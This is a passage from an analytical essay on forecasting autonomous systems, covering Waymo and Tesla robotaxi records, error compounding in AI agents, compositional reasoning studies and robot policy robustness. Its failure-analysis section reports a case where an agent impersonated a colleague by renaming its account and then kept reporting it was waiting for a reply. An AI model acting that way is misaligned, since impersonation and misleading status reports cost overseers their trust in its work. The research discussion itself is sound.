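| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 |

Waymo's smallest advantage in the table is in front-to-rear crashes, which one might expect on any road with a line of traffic. Some of these are probably people driving into the back of a Waymo, which the robotaxi can't always prevent, however well it drives. The table compares Waymo with human drivers, so it doesn't show that intersections were easy for the engineers. But it does show that driverless cars could eventually handle busy intersections, despite the features that put city streets outside the range of Musk's two ends.

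### Why freeways came later

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, after years of testing and five years after its first public driverless rides in the city. Its engineers said freeways took longer because critical events are rare there, which leaves them with less to learn from and less proof that the car is ready. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, said freeway driving is easy to learn but very hard to master without a human as backup.

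Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had found freeway driving easy more than a decade earlier. Around 2012, it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on the freeway while the employees supervised. It dropped the product after finding that people stopped watching the road.

The freeway service ran for about six months before its first halt. In May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway sections that were closed for construction, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. In June, it recalled its cars over the construction-zone problem. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

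The correction didn't hold. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The encounter with the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 happened the next day. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where workers and equipment were present.

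California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. That was five of the 13 areas where it operates: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on city streets continued. The recall over closed lanes and hand-directed traffic followed later in November. California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the company has given no date.

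Waymo points out that the recent construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Its defenders could add that people drive into work zones too, and that the department cited no crash rate. Waymo's published safety comparison can't show whether its cars handle freeway work zones better than people do, because its human benchmark excludes freeways. The department had a good reason not to wait for crash statistics. An error that repeats after a recall is likely to happen again, and at freeway speed it could kill a road worker the first time one is in the way, since a car at 65 mph has about 4.7 times the energy it has at 30 mph.

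Highways were therefore an easy end for a supervised car and a hard one for a driverless car, because the standard of success differs even on the same road. A supervised car has to handle the highway's many ordinary miles, and its driver deals with the occasional closure. A driverless car also has to handle the closure, or at least stop somewhere safe.

Tesla's record supports the same conclusion. Tesla used different sensors and software, and its supervised cars had driven on highways for years, but it also put its driverless cars on city streets first.

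That order doesn't reflect difficulty alone. Taxi customers are concentrated in cities, and a company that expects some mistakes would rather make them at 25 mph. The inference from the ends still fails, because the fifth premise, that the standard stays the same, was already false at one end. Tesla had mastered highways only to the standard for supervised driving, so a forecaster in 2019 who wanted to predict driverless service should not have counted them as mastered.

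### Moving to new cities

Transfer from one city to another has gone much better. Waymo took more than three and a half years to go from a public driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to one open to everyone in San Francisco. In the summer of 2025 it served five metropolitan areas. By November 2026 it served 13 by Aguilar Prieto's count, or 15 according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company says that in a new city it compares the car's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and then adjusts the software. It has also said that each new city brings fewer peculiarities.

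That description comes from the company and doesn't quantify the engineering work. Money and vehicles also affect how fast a service can spread. The crash data offer a partial check. Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark, 3.4 times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, only 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix. In Atlanta, one of the newer cities, Waymo's rate is 0.81, against 6.44 for human drivers. So the cars kept most of their advantage when they moved to cities where human drivers crash much more often, though Atlanta's rate reflects only about seven crashes.

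This success is consistent with the failure on freeways. A new city has most of the same features as the old ones, including traffic lights, crosswalks, parked vans and left turns across traffic. Predicting performance in Atlanta from results in Phoenix and San Francisco is therefore closer to generalizing from tested cases to new cases of the same kind. Waymo also tests in each city before opening its service there, so it doesn't have to rely on that prediction alone.

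Waymo's engineers make a new city more familiar by first mapping its lanes, curbs, signs, crosswalks and traffic lights in detail. The car compares this map with what its sensors detect, so it can account for a stop sign hidden behind an overgrown tree, for example. Maps help least where the road has changed since the last survey, such as at a construction closure, where the map may show an open lane that cones now block. This may be partly why closures have been so troublesome, although neither Waymo nor the regulator has given it as the cause.

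A limited service area helps in a different way, by changing the task distribution. A robotaxi company can leave out a mountain road, a difficult junction or a snowstorm that an ordinary driver might have to handle. Tesla's area in Austin grew from about 272 square miles early in 2026 to 689 in December, according to 凤凰网, though enthusiasts found that they couldn't book rides in all of it. The detour around the railroad crossings shows that a company can also leave out individual features inside the boundary. Each omission makes the service safer but less informative about driving in general, since successful trips that avoid railroad crossings are no evidence of how the cars would handle them.

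Remote staff help with some of the situations the cars still can't handle alone. Waymo's staff only advise a stuck car, which keeps control of the steering and brakes, while Tesla's can drive the car themselves. Motorhead found five reports of Tesla robotaxis crashing while a remote operator was driving, and three of those crashes happened after the monitors left. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no crash in which a remote operator was driving.

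The absence of remote-driving crashes at Waymo and Zoox doesn't show how often their cars need advice, and Tesla's five crashes don't show how often its cars need a remote driver. Reimer prefers to call even Waymo's cars "highly automated" rather than "driverless" because people help them remotely. This reliance on people hardly matters when forecasting taxi service, as long as each helper can look after many cars, but it matters a great deal when forecasting a car that customers can own and take anywhere.

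Waymo has argued that the whole route from driver assistance to driverless cars is a mistake. In a post quoted in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026), Waymo's head of AI foundations, Srikanth Thirumalai, calls that route "a false summit" and says that only a purpose-built system, hardened by driving without a human aboard, can safely reach full autonomy. Waymo has an obvious interest in this view, and Tesla had already weakened the case for it by the time the post appeared in August 2026. Since January, Tesla had been carrying passengers without anyone at the wheel, using a modified version of its supervised software. The more modest part of Thirumalai's claim has held up better. Even with a very large number of supervised miles, Tesla needed more than five years of work before its first driverless rides, which began in one city.

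### Forecasts and outcomes

Musk was one of many people who made dated predictions about self-driving. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of predictions on January 1, 2018, mostly that something would not happen before a given year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made about a dozen bets on driverless taxis from 2016 onward. In 2023 he wrote about losing them.

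| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016: 60% chance of driverless ride-hailing in ten US cities by July 2023 | Far short at the deadline; at least 13 areas by November 2026 |
| Brooks, January 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off in a major US city before 2032, even in a limited area | Waymo, open to everyone in San Francisco from June 2024 |
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |
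| Musk, October 2019: supervised city driving for selected owners by the end of 2019 | October 2020 |
| Musk, January 2025: paid rides without supervision in Austin in June 2025 | Rides from June 2025, without a monitor from January 2026 |
| Musk, July 2025: robotaxi service for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars |

Musk's worst forecast was about driverless cars in large numbers, and he made it six months before the remark about filling the gap. The million robotaxis he promised for 2020 are now one of the targets in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved in 2025. His forecast of supervised city driving was much better, although it took twelve months instead of two. His January 2025 forecast for Austin was better still, off by seven months. By then Tesla had years of experience on city streets, so he no longer had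 to infer performance there from highways and parking lots. Even with this more direct evidence, his July 2025 forecast was too optimistic.

Musk's public dates may have been partly advertising, and nobody can measure his motives, so the dates are a poor test of his own reasoning. They are a better test of the reasoning of people who believed them because highways and parking lots seemed to be finished, and who needed a better reason than his confidence.

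Christiano, who wasn't selling cars, thought that seven years was a long time and that skeptics were too confident the technology's limits would last that long. Looking back, he wrote that the evidence he had in 2016 justified a probability of 30% to 40%, not 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He concluded that things take longer than one expects, that ten cities is a lot, and that the experts' skepticism was evidence of real obstacles, even when the experts couldn't explain them clearly.

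One lost proposition can't show that 60% was too high, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. His dozen bets add little evidence because nearly all of them were on the same event. The timing is more informative. Waymo passed ten areas some time between the summer of 2025 and November 2026, about ten years after his forecast instead of seven. He was wrong about the deadline but much closer than someone who expected the technology to stay at its 2016 level.

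Brooks made the opposite mistake. He expected a taxi service of this kind to take at least fourteen years, and Waymo had one in about six and a half. His prediction holds only if remote advice or pickup points a short walk from the door disqualify a service as driverless. He was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly from city to city. He also predicted that a more restricted kind would not reach half of the hundred largest US cities before 2028. With 13 to 15 areas served in late 2026, that prediction may well come true.

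All three forecasters knew that cars could drive themselves on highways, yet they disagreed by more than a decade about what would follow, so mastery of the easy ends could not have shown which of them was right. They differed on how hard it would be to handle rare cases without a driver and how fast a company could repeat its success in new places. In 2018, the useful evidence on both questions would have been the record of Waymo's early driverless tests around Phoenix, such as how often the cars needed help and whether that rate was falling.

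Musk's current forecast has the same structure as the one from 2019. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on its October 2026 call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars the following year. Tesla now has a record of supervised driving nearly everywhere and of driverless driving in selected parts of a few cities. A customer's car would have to be driverless outside those areas too, on highways and over railroad crossings, and probably without a remote operator for each owner who gets stuck. Neither record covers that combination. The new promise may also exclude some of the owners who heard the first one. On the same call, Tesla skipped one of the top shareholder questions, which was about upgrades for cars with HW3, the computer it began installing in 2019.

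## Why having each skill does not guarantee the combination

Many jobs, such as operating customers' own cars without a driver, combine things that machines have so far done only separately. A machine with every skill a job needs can still fail at the job. Its occasional errors may accumulate as the number of steps grows. Its skills may interfere with one another when used together. It may also choose the wrong skill for a situation when nobody specifies which one to use.

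A delivery car that changes lanes, yields to cyclists and reads signs well in separate tests can still fail on the road in three ways. It may do each of these correctly 99% of the time but have to do them two thousand times a day, and so still make mistakes every day. A cyclist may swerve in front of it halfway through a lane change. Or a parked van may block the street, and the car has to decide whether to wait, reverse or squeeze past.

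### Errors that accumulate over steps

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and any error ruins the result. Then:

chance of finishing the task = p^n

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 0.95^20 ≈ 36% of the time. Someone who tested only single steps would see two systems that nearly always work, yet the second fails almost two-thirds of 20-step tasks.

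The same formula makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible tasks ten times as long. A forecaster who ignores how per-step success rates multiply will expect too much of today's systems on long tasks, and may also underestimate how quickly they will improve.

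Real tasks rarely come divided into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured length as METR does, in skilled-human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of that human time. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, and Ord's model keeps it constant. If the hazard rate is λ, then:

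chance of success on a task of length t = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is the length at which this equals 0.5, which is −ln(0.5) / λ, or 0.693 / λ. The 80% horizon is −ln(0.8) / λ, or 0.223 / λ. Dividing one by the other gives:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

The hazard rate cancels out, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for good and bad agents alike. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Under this model, an agent that can do one day's work also can't necessarily do two, because a 50% chance of completing each day's work gives only a 25%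 chance of completing both.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / 50% horizon)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which imply these success rates:

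| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than simple multiplication predicts, but worse on short ones. The correction matters most for jobs that need high reliability. With a constant hazard, an agent whose 50% horizon is ten hours has a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about half a minute. Ord warns that METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the new formula does, so the true figure is uncertain.

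It is also unclear whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. If the hazard is constant within every task, the success rates for two-hour tasks are 81% and 1%. The average falls from 50% to 41%, while a constant hazard across all tasks would lower it to 25%. The hazard appears to fall only because some tasks are harder than others. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of this kind can't rule out even a hazard that rises during each task.

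Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the hazard changes during a task. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41% of the time (the average of 81% and 1%), as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If the hazard fell during a task, the two-hour attempt would succeed more often than both one-hour attempts together. Zhao applied a test based on this comparison to METR's data and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. The hazard seemed to rise for the five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases. In the newer release, the signs of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

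The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, which can't be confirmed from the data. The flatter curve is useful for predicting average success on tasks like METR's, whatever its cause, but it isn't good evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

Other experiments have compared actual results with the estimates from multiplying success rates. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success followed the formula p^n in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, concludes that success often falls faster than that. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 76% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22%. For the average of all ten models, however, the same calculation predicts about 34%, and the actual average was 50.5%. Although averaging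 over models is crude, multiplication probably gave estimates that were too low for some of them. It is a reasonable first guess, but it can be too high or too low.

Errors are also not always independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A steady error rate at each step would not produce that pattern.

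### Noticing and repairing errors

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that any error ruins the task, so an agent that repairs its errors can succeed more often than the product. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but immediately repairs four out of five. Its effective error rate is 1%, and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks, compared with 36% without repairs.

Repairs can help even when they come late. In another invented example, an agent goes off track on 1% of steps and has a 25% chance of getting back on track at each step after that. In the long run it is on track 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or about 96%, of the time, so it has about a 96% chance of being on track at the end whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. But if each step also has a 0.1% chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of avoiding such damage over 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.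 Success on long tasks therefore depends on how many of its errors the agent can notice and reverse.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read and annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

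In another run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could probably search a directory and send a message correctly, but it never checked whether the message had reached the right person.

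The 95 runs were all failures, so they can't show how often agents repair their mistakes and go on to succeed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested diagnosis directly by asking six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the step where a run had gone wrong. They identified the exact step in up to 63% of short scientific runs but in no more than 27% of long software runs. Judging whether a run had failed at all was much easier. An agent that detects only that it has failed can start again, but it can't identify which part of its work to keep.

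Earlier models were also more likely to make a mistake if they had already made one. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by the fifteenth. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors of their own, and making the models larger didn't prevent this.

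Models trained to write out their thinking before answering were no longer affected by earlier wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176, which corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. By 2025 the best models had largely overcome this failure, although adding is easier than most long tasks because the order doesn't matter.

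### Combinations that nobody has practised

Even a machine that makes no errors on single skills may have trouble using them together. With 100 skills, the number of different sets of four is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225

A person who practised every set of four skills drawn from 100, spending ten minutes on each set and working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 327 years. A model can practise much faster, but jobs involve more than 100 skills, and 1,000 skills give about 41 billion sets of four. Most of these sets can't have come up in training, so the model needs a general ability to combine skills.

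The number of possible skill combinations exaggerates the difficulty, because most skills don't affect each other. Someone who can spell and do long division can do both in one letter. Combining skills becomes harder when one changes what another requires. Braking hard for a cyclist is usually right when a car is staying in its lane, but halfway through a lane change it may leave the car blocking two lanes.

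Researchers first measured the problem in language models with two-part questions, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer, a model has to know that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the share of cases in which a model gets both parts right separately but the combined question wrong. Errors on the single facts can't explain these failures, since the model got both facts right.

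Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, when they asked GPT-3 models two-part questions about celebrities and general knowledge. The gap was about 40% and did not shrink in larger models, which improved faster on single facts than on combinations. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found that the gap persisted in newer models on a wider range of tasks, such as giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word.

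A model that can write down "86" before answering has an easier task, because it then only has to answer an ordinary question about element 86. Without that step, the results depend on how the model learned the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o were taught invented facts. They couldn't combine two of these facts without written reasoning, but sometimes could when one of the two was real. Recent models do better on real facts. According to *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop latent no cot reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-part questions and 34% of three-part questions correctly without writing anything down, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

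Dziri and colleagues studied longer chains of steps in *Faith and Fate* (2023), using multiplication of long numbers, logic puzzles and a standard optimization problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. A version of GPT-3 trained on multiplication was nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of solutions seen in training and had not learned a general procedure.

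Later work suggests that models can learn to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), taught a model invented operations on text, one at a time, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two of them. The model improved on longer chains that it had never practised, and on a different kind of problem, provided it had already learned the single skills involved. Neither practice on single operations nor training to imitate correct solutions to the chained problems had this effect. A developer may therefore need to train on only a small share of the four million combinations, though invented text operations are much simpler than the skills of an ordinary job.

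### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves.

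Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight disks, which take 255, almost none of the solutions it considered were correct. If "almost perfect" means 98%, the same error rate per move would still give about 85% at 255 moves, so the fall was far steeper than accumulated errors would produce. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. In another puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, Claude failed with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves.

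*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the test. The river puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs because the boat was too small, but models still got a zero for not solving it. Models' outputs also sometimes cut a long list of moves short, with a note that this was deliberate. In a preliminary test with few trials, Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, and several models did very well with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves.

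In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and the largest towers but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before a model could have run out of space.

The two results are compatible. Lawsen's test suggests that the models knew the procedure, and Apple's shows that they couldn't reliably carry it out by hand. Apple excluded programs in order to study reasoning, but an employer has no reason to exclude them. For a forecast about a job, the relevant system is the model with its tools, and that combination was already strong on the Tower of Hanoi. Tools help less when the solver has to search for the next move, as in the river puzzle, unless the model can also write a program to do the search.

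Several of the failures in these older studies have largely disappeared. Current reasoning models multiply three-digit numbers and answer two-part questions with little trouble, and agents routinely write programs to carry out long mechanical sequences of steps.

### Where current models still fail

Current models have more trouble when each step depends on what they find out along the way. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, studied tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. They distinguish a task's *work*, the number of operations it needs, from its *depth*, the number of times the agent has to read a result before it can decide what to do next. An agent can finish fifty independent operations with one script, so a task can involve a lot of work but little depth. Of the 296 solved tasks in four AI-generated collections, 94% took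 three turns or fewer when the agent knew its turns were limited. In two collections that people had written or reviewed, tasks with both a lot of work and more depth were harder for models, but tasks with only one of the two weren't. Counting steps can therefore make a task look harder than it is.

Huang and colleagues then built 105 deeper tasks, most of them in six parts. Every part contains at least one point where the usual method goes wrong, which the instructions don't mention. None of six current models completed half the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best with 47%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 44%. Sonnet passed an average of 88% of the parts it reached, while the weakest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, passed 74%. Over six parts, that difference grew to 47% against 16%. Anthropic has stronger models than Sonnet 5.5, and some of them might complete half the tasks, but the results show that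 the chance of failure still builds up across parts for models in wide use.

The tools around a model can change how quickly its performance falls as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one kind of task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. When the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, its scores fell the least of all the systems compared.

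*LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors that models made in long data analyses by cause. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of a model's errors came from the length of the work, for example when it used an outdated version of the data or built on an earlier wrong result. The rest were errors in coding, planning or statistics. Testing each skill separately would have missed most of these failures.

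### Is a project a bundle of tasks?

A test usually makes clear which skill is needed, but in ordinary work people often have to decide that themselves. A programmer trying to find out why a billing system charges some customers twice must choose whether to read the code, search the records or call the bank. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that such decisions are a large part of big projects, and that a list of tasks leaves them out.

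The essay compares two of its author's software projects. In 2005 he and two friends built Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a company he founded in 2011, took dozens of engineers and about 100 person-years. There he had to look through a month of breakdowns for a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. After the largest customer left, the company spent months working out what its advantage was. He thinks he could not have done this work in 2005, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way at Scalyr.

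He also points out that doing a task changes the person who does it. A programmer who finishes one part of a system understands the rest a little better, and twenty small insights may eventually lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates those insights.

The opposing view is that large projects mostly need more of what medium ones need. Second Thoughts quotes an unpublished forecast that an agent that can break down tasks, plan and correct its mistakes will handle longer tasks by "essentially applying the same skills over and over". If so, going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks should be easier than going from one hour to two.

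The example of the agent that recovers from its mistakes gives this view some support, because an agent that recovers reliably and does no permanent damage doesn't have to fail at any particular length. Greenblatt's trials, in which agents did months of useful work on easily checked software, also support it for projects where tests keep revealing what is wrong.

But the example assumed that errors are as easy to notice and repair in a long project as in a short one. A poor choice about how to store customer records may cause no trouble for a year, and by then a hundred other parts of the system may depend on it. If large projects contain many errors like that, an agent's chance of recovery falls as projects grow, and skill at medium projects predicts skill at large ones less well. The essay's evidence for this is one engineer's experience, and he did learn what he needed, partly by fumbling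 through larger projects at Google. An agent might learn the same way, though it would get feedback on its biggest decisions only once per year-long project.

Some valuable work may never require such skills. A reader who researches language models replied that a typical project in that field takes three to four months, and that even the largest projects divide well into parts. He expected AI to be able to do medium-sized research projects by 2028.

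The author's own estimate was later, in early 2035. He calculated that going from two-hour tasks to 100 person-years takes about 16 doublings, at seven months each. At the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January 2026, 16 doublings would take just under four years. Both calculations treat every doubling as equally hard, but the two sides disagree about whether that is true. Researchers could test this by giving agents increasingly long projects in one field without dividing them into tasks. If the same skills are enough, success should level off as the projects get longer.

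## Robots in factories, in demonstrations and in homes

A factory arm can make the same weld for years because engineers program its path and a fixture holds each part in the same position. Demonstrations are the other easy end. In them, a robot that learned from examples may fold a shirt, open a drawer and run a coffee maker, but its makers often report a modest success rate or don't report one. The middle is everyday work with objects in places nobody has prepared, such as clearing a stranger's kitchen table, done reliably enough that people would pay for it.

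Factories and demonstrations, the two easy ends of the distribution, both depend on preparation. In a factory, engineers arrange the surroundings to suit the robot arm. In a demonstration, the robot may have been prepared through its training data. Physical Intelligence, a Californian company that develops general-purpose robot models, has pointed out that robots in impressive demonstrations typically work in one specific environment, often with data collected in the same scene or a very similar one. Homes usually have neither kind of preparation. According to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), robots there must understand natural language, handle a great variety of objects they have not encountered before and carry out long tasks.

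Factory work is at the easy end of the distribution only for an arm that runs a fixed program. At a robotics conference in 2026, 48 teams entered a contest with three typical industrial tasks: repositioning metal parts, moving bottles, and scanning and sorting parcels. Only one team earned full marks on any of the tasks with real robots, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026).

### How a robot policy works

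A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its next movement. Many current policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and an instruction and put out motor commands. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on π0.5, a model that Physical Intelligence released in 2025. The policy receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, the positions of its joints, and a code for one of 100 tasks instead of a written instruction. It predicts the next 30 commands for the wheels, torso, arms and grippers, which cover about one second of movement at the speed of the demonstrations. The robot carries out most of these commands, then takes new images, and the policy predicts again.

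The policy learns by imitation. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and their commands. During training, the computer mixes each recorded stretch of commands with random noise:

noisy commands = t × noise + (1 − t) × recorded commands

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes the images and the noisy commands as input, and training adjusts it to predict the noise minus the recorded commands. When the robot is working, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts a small part of the predicted difference in each of 20 steps, which leaves a usable movement. This method suits tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a policy that learned the average movement would hit the cup, but one that starts from random noise can go around either side.

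None of these inputs includes touch. A person who picks up a wet glass feels it slip and tightens their grip, but the policy has to infer the slip from images in which the gripper's fingers may hide the point of contact. Larchenko and colleagues added a rule that can detect an empty gripper, though not a slipping glass. If the gripper closes completely at a stage where people seldom closed it in the demonstrations, the program treats this as a miss and reopens the gripper.

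Contact also makes small errors serious, since a finger a centimeter off may push a cup away instead of gripping it. After such a miss, the policy is in a situation its training barely covered, because the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues found that many attempts ended because of a single failed grasp.

### Small changes to a familiar scene

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and soup cans. The standard test repeats the tasks, objects and scenes from the training demonstrations, with the objects shifted too slightly to notice. By 2025, several policies scored above 95%. Two groups of researchers then made changes that would hardly trouble a person.

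Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies with seven kinds of change, one at a time. These are the success rates of three policies under six of them:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
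| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

The standard scores differ by less than three percentage points, so they don't reveal that one policy keeps most of its ability when the camera moves and another loses nearly all of it. Performance also fell abruptly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the target object step by step from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the distance exceeded 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 lasted until about 0.4. Inferring performance in the middle from the ends only works if success changes gradually, and here it went from near-perfect to zero over a short distance.

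The policies seemed to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, but Fei and colleagues found that this could be because they largely ignored the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its score on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues saw a policy make nearly the same movement for a string of random letters as for the real instruction, and reach for a bottle of salad dressing that they had removed. The standard scores were equally consistent with a policy that follows instructions and one that repeats the movement that goes with a familiar scene, so only the altered tests could be used to distinguish the two.

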